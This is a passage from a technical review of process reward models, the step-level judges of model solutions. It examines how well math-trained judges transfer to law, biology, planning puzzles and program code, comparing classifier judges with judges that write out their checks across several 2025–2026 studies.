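The trained judge beats a prompted model that can't write anything before its verdict. When the prompted model can write a single critique first, it matches or beats the trained judge on three sets and comes within half a point on the fourth. The two teams used different prompts, and the critiques had the advantage of covering the whole solution, so writing may not account for the entire gap of 12 to 15 points between the first and third rows. Still, the two kinds of prompted judge clearly differ enough that a comparison with one is hard to interpret unless we know which kind was used. The trained judge also needs much less compute, since it reads each solution once and writes nothing.

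Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their judge may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at locating errors, but argue that this matters less when the judge is used in practice. They had ten PRMs choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to problems from three mathematics sets. The average share solved was between 60.0% and 60.8% for all ten, and the highest possible was 69.1%. The Math-Shepherd judge scored 60.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 60.6%, although their ProcessBench averages are 31.5 and 73.5. Judges can therefore score about the same at choosing solutions even when they differ greatly at finding errors, which is a reason for caution about the next set of results.

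### Law, biology and philosophy

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested math-trained judges on about 150 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, using solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The final answer was chosen by a majority vote that weighted each solution by its lowest step score. If a judge gives every solution the same score, the result is an ordinary majority vote, so a bad judge does less damage here than in best-of-N.

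The table shows the percentage-point change from the ordinary vote, with 16 solutions per question. Zeng and colleagues say the Qwen judge was trained on PRM800K.

| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | −0.13 | +0.67 |
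| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61% | +0.40 | +0.71 |

With 150 questions, one question is worth 0.67 points, so the Qwen judge's gains in law, philosophy, biology and history each amount to less than one question. The gains in physics and chemistry are larger, which fits the 2023 exam results and suggests that what transferred was the ability to check calculations.

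The small gains don't prove that the judges couldn't detect errors in law or history. As shown above, the selection test can miss large differences, and a judge can't help much if the wrong solutions all give the same answer. But a judge with more knowledge of the subject gains more on the same test, so there was room for improvement.

To train such a judge, Zeng and colleagues started from a math-trained PRM and added labeled solutions from all 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct marked the first bad step, leaving 84,098 solutions after filtering. In law, the resulting judge, VersaPRM, beat the majority vote by 7.9 points, against 1.3 for the Qwen judge. (The Qwen figure differs from the one in the table, presumably because the number of solutions per question does.)

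The improvement shows that labels from a subject help step judges in that subject. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because the training and test questions came from the same exam and one model wrote all the solutions.

The labeling is a useful test of a prompted judge outside mathematics. The 70B model's prompt included the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. Zeng and colleagues checked its labels by hand and agreed with 83% of those on solutions it had passed and 70% of those on solutions it had faulted. When they removed both the answer and the definitions, agreement fell to 7% for passed solutions and 62% for faulted ones. They removed the two together, so it isn't clear which mattered more, and the check covered only 30 questions. Still, the result suggests that a large general model can't be assumed to judge every subject well without such help.

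### Coherence between steps

*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to make the judge depend less on subject knowledge. The judge receives only the question, the previous step and the current step, instead of the whole solution so far. It learns to assess whether the current step follows soundly from the previous one.

The researchers also relabeled VersaPRM's 84,098 training solutions, marking a step as bad if it contains a false statement or miscalculation, misreads the problem, commits a logical fallacy or goes in an irrelevant direction. Under these stricter labels, the first error comes earlier in 42.8% of the solutions, and about a quarter of those previously labeled entirely correct are now marked as containing an error.

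Across nine subjects with little connection to mathematics, ContextPRM beat the majority vote by 6.5 points, VersaPRM by 2.2, and the math-trained judges by about 0.5. ContextPRM and VersaPRM share a base model and training solutions, so this is a fairly clean comparison of the two methods. Adding only ContextPRM's new labels or only its new input improved VersaPRM's result by roughly a point or less, while adding both improved it by 4.3 points.

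In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. The judge with only the restricted input did 0.67 points better than VersaPRM, even though a line of algebra often depends on something much further back. The loss therefore appears only when the restricted input is combined with the new labels.

Whether the judge really learned a general sense of logical flow is less certain. False statements still count as bad, and some of the paper's own examples of success are about facts. One question asks which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. The answer is riboflavin, and a solution wrongly claims that it is biotin. VersaPRM gave that step 0.98 and *ContextPRM* gave it 0.01. The claim is perfectly coherent with the step before it, so rejecting it takes knowledge of biochemistry. (The next step concludes that biotin is essential, and ContextPRM gave it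 a full 1.00, much as the judge in the worked example accepted a correct calculation from a wrong number.)

Better evidence of transfer comes from versions of ContextPRM trained on one subject at a time. The average gain over the majority vote was 3.6 points for the version trained on psychology, 3.4 for philosophy, 2.9 for health, 1.7 for physics and 1.2 for history. The researchers think that training on logic-heavy subjects helps more than training on fact-heavy ones, but this fits the health and physics results poorly. They also suggest that material unlike mathematics adds more to a judge already trained on mathematics, which explains the physics result better but not the history result.

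### Training on planning problems

Pisano and Navigli added training data in which every label follows from fixed rules. They wrote planning puzzles in PDDL, a formal language that specifies which actions are possible in each situation and what each one changes. The puzzles include the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. A planning program that always finds a shortest solution then helps to grade each possible move:

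| Move | Label |
|---|---|
| Impossible in the current situation | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Requires going back to an earlier situation | 0.5 |
| Possible, but not on any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| On a shortest solution | 1 |

These labels combine legality with progress, two of the definitions that gave different results in the office-agent example. Templates turn the moves into sentences, giving about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems.

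Pisano and Navigli trained judges with and without this planning data and tested them on MR-Ben, a benchmark of step-by-step solutions in mathematics, biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. The full benchmark also requires an explanation and a correction of each error, which a classifier judge can't give, so they scored only whether the judge found the first error. The figures are F1 scores before and after adding the planning data.

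| Base model and original training data | MR-Ben mathematics | Average of the other five subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 47.5 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 39.3 → 44.4 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Math-Shepherd* | 25.8 → 43.2 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, already trained | 55.5 → 56.1 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

Every judge improved outside mathematics. The ranking also changed. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is 11 points ahead of the Llama judge with planning data, but elsewhere it is 7.5 points behind. A developer who chose a judge by its mathematics score would pick the wrong one for biology or medicine.

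It is harder to say how much of this is due to planning itself, because the added data roughly doubled the number of labeled steps for the PRM800K judges, and no judge was trained on the same amount of extra mathematics for comparison. A simpler change had a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues had counted PRM800K's neutral steps as correct, while Pisano and Navigli gave them a middle value and trained the judge to predict a number. With the same base model and dataset, this raised the average score outside mathematics from 21.4 to 27.6, slightly more than the planning data added afterwards.

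The largest failures of the math-trained judges were on the planning problems. The PRM800K judge from the ProcessBench study accepted every correct sequence of moves but found only 0.8% of the errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did better, with an F1 of 44.0, but scored only 17.3 on Rooms, a navigation puzzle left out of the training data. After training on the other puzzles, it scored 92.1 on the main planning test and 90.3 on Rooms. Something it learned therefore carried over to a new set of rules, but all the puzzles use the same kind of templated text, so the gain could reflect familiarity with the format as well as a better grasp of what makes a move legal or useful.

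## Classifiers compared with judges that write out their checks

A reasoning judge writes before it scores, so it can use what its base model knows about physics, law or programming. This might help it transfer better than a classifier judge trained on the same mathematics. Two studies have compared the two kinds of judge directly, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### What writing adds within mathematics

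In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how writing out checks affects a judge's performance in mathematics, the subject it was trained on. They had QwQ-32B check solutions to MATH problems step by step, writing an analysis of each step and a short program to test it. They trained one seven-billion-parameter judge to write the analysis and program before giving its verdict. They trained a second judge on the same solutions and labels to answer only "Yes" or "No", which makes it a classifier judge.

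The judge that gave only verdicts averaged an F1 of 60.0 on ProcessBench, while the one that wrote out its checks first averaged 75.2. Voting over eight written checks raised the second score to 80.5. Most of the gain came from the analysis. With eight votes, a judge trained to write only the analysis scored 78.8, and one trained to write and run only the programs scored 69.6. Changing the rule for turning rollout counts into labels changed the average of the judge that wrote out its checks by just two points.

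This effect is large, but the judge learned to write its checks from a bigger model's, so it also had a better teacher. Zhao and colleagues leave code and general reasoning to future work, so their results don't show whether the advantage holds outside mathematics.

### A judge trained on a thousand checks

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues did test that in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025). They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks that were short enough, had the right format and agreed with the human label on every step. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on these checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels, to produce a judge called ThinkPRM. The classifier judge they compared it with started from the same model but was trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K.

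Neither judge had step labels from outside mathematics. The out-of-domain tests used 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. ThinkPRM beat the classifier judge by 8 percentage points on physics, with 32 candidate solutions per question, and by 4.5 points on code.

Those margins amount to about seven physics questions and nine programming problems, so chance could explain much of them. The physics margin was also measured with the largest number of candidates, where the classifier judge's accuracy dropped sharply. Physics is a fairly easy case for transfer. Math-trained classifier judges had already done better there than in law or history, probably because it involves so much calculation.

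Khalifa and colleagues may also have made the comparison unfair to the classifier judge by using only the score of the last step. Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum and the product of the step scores work better for judges trained on human labels. This probably explains only part of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, Lee and colleagues' classifier judge did 0.6 to 1.7 points worse with the last step's score than with the minimum.

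The amount of training is a more serious problem for the comparison. Khalifa and colleagues also trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000. It got better at mathematics but somewhat worse on the out-of-domain tasks (they give no figures for the drop). The classifier judge had learned from 98,000 mathematical solutions, so its out-of-domain performance may have dropped too. Khalifa and colleagues also trained classifier judges on smaller samples, but they report those results only for ProcessBench. ThinkPRM's advantage on physics and code could therefore come partly from having less mathematical training. Even then, writing out the checks would explain some of the advantage, because a judge that can already reason about a solution needs few labels to become useful.

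Some of the improvement from training seems to have come from getting the model to finish and give an answer. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted the 14B base model to say whether a solution was correct, 13.3% of its outputs on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench were unusable. Some ran on until they hit the length limit, and others solved the problem afresh instead of checking the solution. Training reduced that share to 2.3% and raised the F1 from 72.8 to 87.3. (Guessing scores 39.1 on this measure, so the figures aren't comparable with the first-error scores given earlier.) Asking the untrained model for the position of the first bad step had already raised its F1 to 77.7, so it could judge mathematics reasonably well before training.

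### Four judges on shared base models

Lee and colleagues also included judges of whole solutions (ORMs) in their comparison. From each base model they trained a classifier judge, a reasoning judge, a classifier ORM and a reasoning ORM. The reasoning ORM reads the whole solution, writes a check and gives one verdict on the final answer. Its training set included every written check whose final verdict was right, whatever the check said about individual steps.

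In mathematics, the results mostly agreed with those of Khalifa and colleagues. The judges were trained on PRM800K and chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. The reasoning ORM and the reasoning judge, which both write out their checks, did better than both classifiers, and the reasoning ORM did slightly better than the reasoning judge. The classifier judge did better than the classifier ORM, which did worse than a majority vote when it was trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

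Lee and colleagues then trained all four kinds of judge on the solutions labeled for VersaPRM, which cover all 14 subjects in the test, MMLU-Pro. The results therefore show how useful it is for judges to write out their checks outside mathematics, but they don't measure transfer from mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each judge, built on a 14B model, chose among 16 solutions.

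| Solutions written by | Majority vote | Classifier ORM | Classifier judge | Reasoning ORM | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

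The reasoning ORM is ahead in every row, by two to five points. Lee and colleagues call the reasoning judge "not competitive", which seems a little harsh because it is within 1.2 points of the classifier judge in every row, behind in three and ahead in two. With only four candidates per question, it trails in all five, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. Surprisingly, it no longer has the clear lead over classifiers that it had in mathematics.

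All these figures count right answers, and none measures whether a judge can find the wrong step. This matters when choosing between the two kinds of judge that write out their checks, because an ORM's single verdict doesn't identify which of an agent's actions to block. An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues suggests that training on final verdicts makes a judge worse at assessing steps. They trained one 1.5B judge on 65,000 checks in which every step verdict matched the labels, and another on 128,000 checks selected only by the final verdict. When the judges guided a search through unfinished solutions to MATH problems, the second did substantially worse despite having nearly twice the data. The two studies are compatible if selecting by the final verdict produces good judges of finished work and poor judges of work in progress, though neither tested this directly.

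Lee and colleagues give several explanations for why the reasoning judge lost its lead outside mathematics, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### Wrong steps followed by right answers

The first explanation is that step judges tend to reject the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, because they are trained on the assumption that nothing after the first error is correct. Lee and colleagues found that both kinds of step judge did particularly badly at predicting that these answers were right. Moving from a 1.5B to a 7B base model improved the ORMs but made the step judges worse, possibly because larger models learn this assumption more thoroughly.

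The ORMs could have done well just by recognizing correct answers to familiar problems. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps of these solutions with steps from other solutions and kept the final step. Scores fell sharply, so the ORMs had been using the reasoning as well as the answer.

Lee and colleagues describe these solutions as recoveries, in which the model notices its mistake and corrects it. Some probably are, but ProcessBench records only the earliest error, and a solution can also reach the right answer because two errors cancel or because the last line doesn't follow from the rest. A step judge that rejects such a solution is doing what it was trained to do. The rejection hurts best-of-N performance but is useful to someone reviewing the work.

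### How errors build up with length

A longer solution also gives a step judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of good steps and rejects a whole solution if it rejects any step in it. If its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects a flawless solution of T steps is

1 − 0.98ᵀ

which is 18% for 10 steps and 64% for 50. To keep the rate at 18% for 50 steps, the judge would have to wrongly reject only 0.4% of good steps. A judge that looks very accurate on short mathematical solutions could therefore be close to useless as a strict filter on long ones.

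These figures are pessimistic because they assume that a judge's errors are independent. A judge that has misread the question will tend to reject several steps of the same solution, which concentrates its errors in fewer solutions. Khalifa and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in ThinkPRM, which became more likely to mark later steps wrong once it had marked one wrong. If a judge that rejected one good step of a solution always rejected all the others, it would reject 2% of flawless solutions at any length. Real judges presumably fall between that extreme and full independence.

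Lee and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is correct, given that all the earlier steps are, and let û_t be the judge's estimate of it. The probability that the whole solution is correct is the product of the u_t, so the error in the logarithm of the judge's estimate is a sum over steps:

Δ = Σ (log û_t − log u_t)

Suppose the error at a step has an average variance of at least σ². Suppose also that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and that the covariance between closer ones is never below −ρ, which limits how far they can cancel. Then

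E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) T

and the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, provided σ² is greater than 2kρ. With σ² = 0.01 and no cancellation, for example, the judge's estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of at least 1.4 after 10 steps and 2 after 50. For a reasoning judge the bound is higher, because each written check is a random sample and adds variance τ² of its own:

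E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² + τ² − 2kρ) T

For ORMs, the corresponding theorem gives an upper limit on the error that doesn't depend on length.

The derivation is short and depends heavily on its assumptions. The ORM result assumes that the variance of an ORM's error has a ceiling that doesn't depend on solution length, which is nearly what it concludes. This assumption may well be false for very long solutions, since length also gives an ORM more text to process and more chances to miss an error. The theorem for classifier judges multiplies the step scores, while the experiments used the minimum. The proofs also assume that if the final step is correct, every earlier step was correct. This excludes the solutions on which the first explanation depends, so the two explanations can't both apply to the same solution.

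Some of the sensitivity to length comes from the aggregation rule, not the judge. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product of the step scores with their geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for a solution with T steps and so doesn't shrink just because a solution is long. Both rules used the same step scores, from seven judges on two sets of mathematical problems. The test deleted a step from one of 32 candidate solutions and replaced another candidate with the shortened version. This changed which solution was selected more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all 14 pairings of judge and problem set, by an average of 9.6 percentage points.

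An unstable choice isn't necessarily worse, though. With a Qwen judge and the unedited candidates, both rules answered 447 of 500 GSM8K problems correctly. On 500 MATH problems, the product answered 372 correctly and the other rule 369.

The MMLU-Pro solutions provide more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues sorted them by length into eight groups, from one or two steps up to 162. As the solutions got longer, both kinds of step judge fell considerably behind the ORMs at predicting whether the answer was right. Lee and colleagues also correlated average solution length with each judge's gain over the majority vote across subjects.

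| Kind of judge | Correlation between length and gain |
|---|---|
| Reasoning ORM | +0.40 |
| Classifier ORM | +0.32 |
| Classifier judge | −0.06 |
| Reasoning judge | −0.61 |

With only 14 subjects, only the reasoning judge's correlation is too large to attribute easily to chance. The theorem predicts that errors grow with length for both kinds of step judge, but the classifier judge's gain is almost unrelated to length. Something else must be limiting the reasoning judge on long solutions.

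### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

Errors in the labels are one possible cause of the weaker results outside mathematics. People labeled PRM800K, but a language model labeled the MMLU-Pro solutions and made a fair number of mistakes. To test the effect of such errors, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels in PRM800K and retrained their judges. The classifier judge was very sensitive to the false labels, and the reasoning judge much less so. Label errors may therefore explain why the classifier judge no longer beat the classifier ORM outside mathematics, but they explain the reasoning judge's decline much less well.

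They also had a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabel the MMLU-Pro solutions, which replaced 60% of the step labels. With 16 candidates, the classifier judge improved by 1.0 point and the reasoning judge by 0.6. These small gains suggest that either label noise wasn't the main problem or the new labels weren't much better than the old ones.

Lee and colleagues put more weight on how they filtered the written checks. They kept a check for the reasoning judge only if it matched every step label up to the first error. If the model writing the checks agreed with each label 95% of the time, independently, 86% of checks on solutions with three correct steps would pass the filter, but only 36% of checks on solutions with twenty. The reasoning ORM's checks had to match only one verdict, whatever the length of the solution.

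Selection kept 28% of the reasoning judge's checks (13.5% in engineering), compared with 51% of the reasoning ORM's. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on length with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of steps by which the training solutions would have to be lengthened or shortened to match the lengths in the test. The distance was 0.2 before selection. After selection it was 0.5 for the reasoning ORM and 3.1 for the reasoning judge (12.7 in engineering). In mathematics, selection instead brought the reasoning judge's training set closer to the test, from 2.8 to 1.6, which fits its good results there.

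The reasoning judge's gain was smaller in subjects where the distance was larger, with a correlation of −0.63. The distance is probably largest in the subjects with the longest solutions, so this correlation and the −0.61 above may reflect the same effect.

A direct test gave the explanation little support. Lee and colleagues relaxed the rule for keeping checks, so that a check on a right answer had to pass every step and a check on a wrong answer had to accompany a solution with at least one step labeled wrong. The share of checks that survived rose to 45.5%, and the distance fell from 3.1 to 2.0. Accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, far below the reasoning ORM's 70.0%. If missing long solutions were the main cause, cutting the distance by a third should probably have closed more of the accuracy gap. The test doesn't rule the explanation out, however, because the remaining distance was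 four times the reasoning ORM's.

Two other differences might matter. The reasoning ORM was trained on 171,780 checks and the reasoning judge on 94,156. In mathematics, where the two training sets were almost the same size, the models performed almost equally. The reasoning judge was also trained on solutions only up to their first wrong step, but received whole solutions in use. The reasoning ORM received whole solutions both times. Lee and colleagues didn't test either difference separately.

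### Results with few labels

In the comparison above, the reasoning judge did no better than the classifier judge outside mathematics, but both were trained on labels from all 14 subjects. Lee and colleagues also trained and tested each of the four kinds of model on a single subject. The two classifiers were much less accurate than their counterparts trained on all 14 subjects, and the classifier ORM lost slightly more accuracy than the classifier judge. The two kinds that write out their checks lost only a little accuracy, and in some subjects they improved.

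Lee and colleagues conclude that judges that write out their checks need fewer training examples than classifiers. That is plausible, since no subject has more than about 7,900 labeled solutions and history has only 1,275. ThinkPRM's success with 1,000 checks also supports this conclusion. But the experiment reduces both the amount and the variety of training data, so the lack of other subjects may have hurt the classifiers as well as the lack of examples.

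In the study's closest thing to a transfer test, the judges trained on MMLU-Pro chose among answers to two sets of exam questions they had not trained on, MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). Both classifiers did clearly worse than both kinds of judge that write out their checks. The reasoning ORM did better than the reasoning judge on answers by SmolLM3-3B and about the same on answers by gemma-2-9b-it. Lee and colleagues left out the other three answer-writing models, which did very poorly on these exams even compared with random guessing. MMLU-Pro includes law and health questions, so the subjects were not new to the judges.

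These results resolve most of the apparent conflict with ThinkPRM. The classifier judge did about as well as the reasoning judge when it had tens of thousands of labeled solutions covering the subjects in the test. Writing out a check helped when there were few labels from the subject or the exam was new. For a developer with a math-trained judge and no step labels in the new field, this favors a judge that writes out its checks. If only finished work needs a score, the reasoning ORM looks like the better of the two.

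That is still an inference from related experiments. A direct test would train all four kinds of judge on PRM800K alone and run them on law, biology and the other subjects. Lee and colleagues had both the math-trained judges and the test questions, but they report those judges' results only in mathematics.

Writing out checks also takes much longer. On MMLU-Pro, with ten written checks per solution, the reasoning judge took about 60 times as long as a classifier, and the reasoning ORM took more than 110 times as long. The extra time can still be worthwhile when candidate solutions take a lot of compute to produce, because fewer of them may be needed. With solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reasoning ORM got 67.6% right by choosing among eight, while the classifier judge got 64.9% by choosing among sixteen.

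Lee and colleagues trained all their judges by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given examples, and updated only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Training all the weights might change the size of the differences, as might reinforcement learning, which other researchers have used on a judge of tool calls. None of the judges could look anything up or run a program while checking. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Khalifa and colleagues tested a judge on an agent's run.

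## Program code

The best evidence that judging skill transfers from mathematics comes from programming. Chen and colleagues trained one classifier judge on mathematics and another on code, then used each to choose among candidate programs. The math-trained judge did about as well as the code-trained one.

### Choosing among programs

Both judges started from Qwen2.5-72B. The first two answer-writing models in the table produced eight candidates per problem, and the third, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced four. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems require short Python functions, LiveCodeBench uses programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

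| Programs by | Chosen by | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | math-trained judge | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| | code-trained judge | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| | majority vote | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| | no choice (one program) | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | math-trained judge | 91.5 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 |
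| | code-trained judge | 89.0 | 78.4 | 29.7 | 60.1 |
| | majority vote | 85.8 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 59.4 |
| | no choice | 82.9 | 77.0 | 25.8 | 57.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | math-trained judge | 89.6 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| | code-trained judge | 86.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 53.1 |
| | majority vote | 86.8 | 76.0 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| | no choice | 84.8 | 70.9 | 36.1 | 54.3 |

The math-trained judge is ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons, level in two and behind in two, with an average lead of 0.9 points. That isn't enough to call it the better judge. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the math-trained judge's leads on it amount to about three, four and six problems, and Chen and colleagues give no error bars. They claim that the two judges are comparable, which the table supports.

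Both judges help less as the programs get better. The math-trained judge beats the majority vote by an average of 4.7 points on the 7B model's programs, 2.4 on the 32B model's and 1.1 on QwQ's, although QwQ also wrote fewer candidates. On BigCodeBench, choosing among QwQ's programs with either judge gave slightly worse results than taking a single program.

The majority vote is a doubtful baseline because two correct programs are seldom identical. It would be sensible to run the programs and vote on their outputs, but Chen and colleagues don't explain whether they did this. Compared with taking one program, the math-trained judge gains 4.7 points on average and the code-trained judge gains 3.8. The paper doesn't report pass@N for these tests, so it is unclear how much more a perfect judge would have gained.

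### Where the skill came from

Qwen2.5-72B almost certainly read a great deal of program code before either judge's training began. Training on step labels may mainly have taught it to express what it already knew as a score, and labels from either subject could do that. In that case the math-trained judge's success on code owes more to its base model than to anything it learned from mathematics. Prompting the untrained model to choose among the same programs would help to settle this. So would smaller judges, but Chen and colleagues varied the judge's size only on mathematics. (The comparison of ThinkPRM with a classifier judge on LiveCodeBench doesn't help, because both of those judges were math-trained.)

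The code-trained judge may also be a weak baseline. Its training problems came from TACO, APPS and CodeContests. Language models wrote both the solutions and the step labels, and Chen and colleagues don't describe running the programs to check the labels. For mathematics, they filtered a mixture of PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data, keeping only the steps on which several models agreed about where the error was. They say that judges trained on this mixture transfer better than judges trained only on code, but they describe no such filter for the code labels.

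The LiveCodeBench results add to this suspicion. The benchmark's contest problems are the ones most like the code-trained judge's training problems, yet that judge never beats the math-trained one there. Perhaps its training labels were poor, or perhaps contest problems are close enough to mathematics that either kind of training works. Testing both judges on mathematics would help to separate these explanations, since a code-trained judge that did badly on both subjects would probably be a bad judge in general. Chen and colleagues compare the two judges only on code.

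Good labels for code seem hard to get. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the best of several complete solutions. Training on mathematics improved their choices in both mathematics and code, while training on code gave only small, unstable gains in mathematics. The paper attributes these weak gains partly to the tests that decide whether a program counts as correct. A buggy program can pass a limited set of tests, and an otherwise correct one can fail because of its formatting.

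Other results show more transfer from code to mathematics. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained a reward model only on code. The model scored 79.9 on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, a test of choosing between responses, while the general reward model SkyworkRM-8B scored 75.0. So mathematics isn't necessarily a better training subject than code. The outcome may depend on how clean the labels are in each subject.

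### The gradient analysis

Chen and colleagues also looked for a reason why a math-trained judge might work on code. They measured how strongly each weight θᵢ in a reference model F contributes when the model processes a response s:

Aᵢ = |θᵢ · ∂F(θ, s)/∂θᵢ|

One study estimated, for each weight in a model, how much the model's output would change if that weight were set to zero. The estimates for all the weights form a profile of each response, and two responses count as similar if their profiles are similar. The study compared mathematics and code responses by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with and without selection by a judge.

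| Mathematics responses | Code responses | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| unselected | unselected | 26.75 |
| selected | unselected | 29.07 |
| unselected | selected | 29.42 |
| selected | selected | 30.95 |

The selected responses are the most alike, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge gives higher scores to similar patterns of reasoning in both subjects. In their example, responses in which the model stops to rethink score higher.

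A simpler possible explanation for the higher similarity is that the judge merely prefers more typical or more carefully written responses. Selecting only the mathematics responses raises their similarity to unselected code responses by 2.3. Selecting only the code responses raises the similarity by 2.7, and selecting both raises it by 4.2, which is less than the sum of the two separate increases. The analysis does not compare these results with those for responses chosen at random or for correctness, and it measures the reference model's weights instead of the judge's. It therefore provides little evidence that the judge learned a form of reasoning common to both subjects.

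### Good programs and good steps

The solutions in the code training set consist of written reasoning followed by a program. A step such as "sort the list, then compare each number with the next" is fairly similar to a step in a mathematical solution. These solutions are therefore close to the judges' mathematical training data, much closer than the actions of a software-engineering agent that edits files and runs commands.

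The table also doesn't show that either judge scored individual steps well. Chen and colleagues mention two ways to score a whole solution, by its lowest step score or by its last, but they don't specify which they used for code. If they used the last step's score, the judge was in effect working as an ORM.

A judge that is very good at recognizing correct programs can still be poor at assessing the reasoning behind them. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 219 pairs of reasoning processes. Both processes in a pair address the same LiveCodeBench problem, but one is sound and the other has a logical flaw. GPT-4o filtered the candidate pairs, and two of the researchers then checked them by hand. The table compares results on these pairs with results on the code part of RewardBench, where the judge chooses between finished programs. Guessing scores 50% on both.

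| Judge | Finished programs | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 98.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, prompted | 98.1% | 63.7% |
| Judge trained on code reasoning, 7B | 88.6% | 62.6% |
| Its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9% | 53.8% |

The two tests differ in difficulty, and the programs in RewardBench come from an older benchmark that the models may have seen in training. Still, a gap of more than 30 points is a good reason not to assume that models that choose well between programs can also judge reasoning well. In the reasoning test, the models give only one verdict on each process, so finding the faulty step would presumably be even harder.

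Reasoning about code can also go wrong without containing a false step, and a judge that only checks each step for false statements will miss the error. In one of *ReCode*'s examples, a model has to write a function that recognizes perfect squares. Its reasoning never considers negative numbers, and the program passes the basic tests but fails the stricter ones in MBPP+.

### Math-trained judges as rewards

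A less favorable result comes from using math-trained judges to train another model. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, took problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and rewrote them as everyday story questions that a model has to answer in prose. Running an accepted program for the original problem supplies the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on these questions by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per question, and compared four rewards:

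- **Final answer:** 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **Checkpoints:** the number of steps of the reference solution that the attempt completed, divided by the total number of steps.
- **PRM800K judge:** the lowest step score from a 7B judge trained on PRM800K.
- **Math-Shepherd judge:** scores from the released 7B *Math-Shepherd* judge.

The table gives the trained model's average scores on several groups of benchmarks. The general reasoning average includes the story questions.

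| Reward | New story questions | General reasoning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2 | 60.2 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
| Final answer | 52.2 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| Checkpoints | 54.5 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 47.5 |
| PRM800K judge | 43.8 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Math-Shepherd judge | 43.9 | 62.1 | 65.3 | 46.0 |

On new questions of the kind used in training, rewarding right answers raised the score by 11 points, while the math-trained judges raised it by less than three points. The Math-Shepherd judge also lowered the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 79.2 to 75.9.

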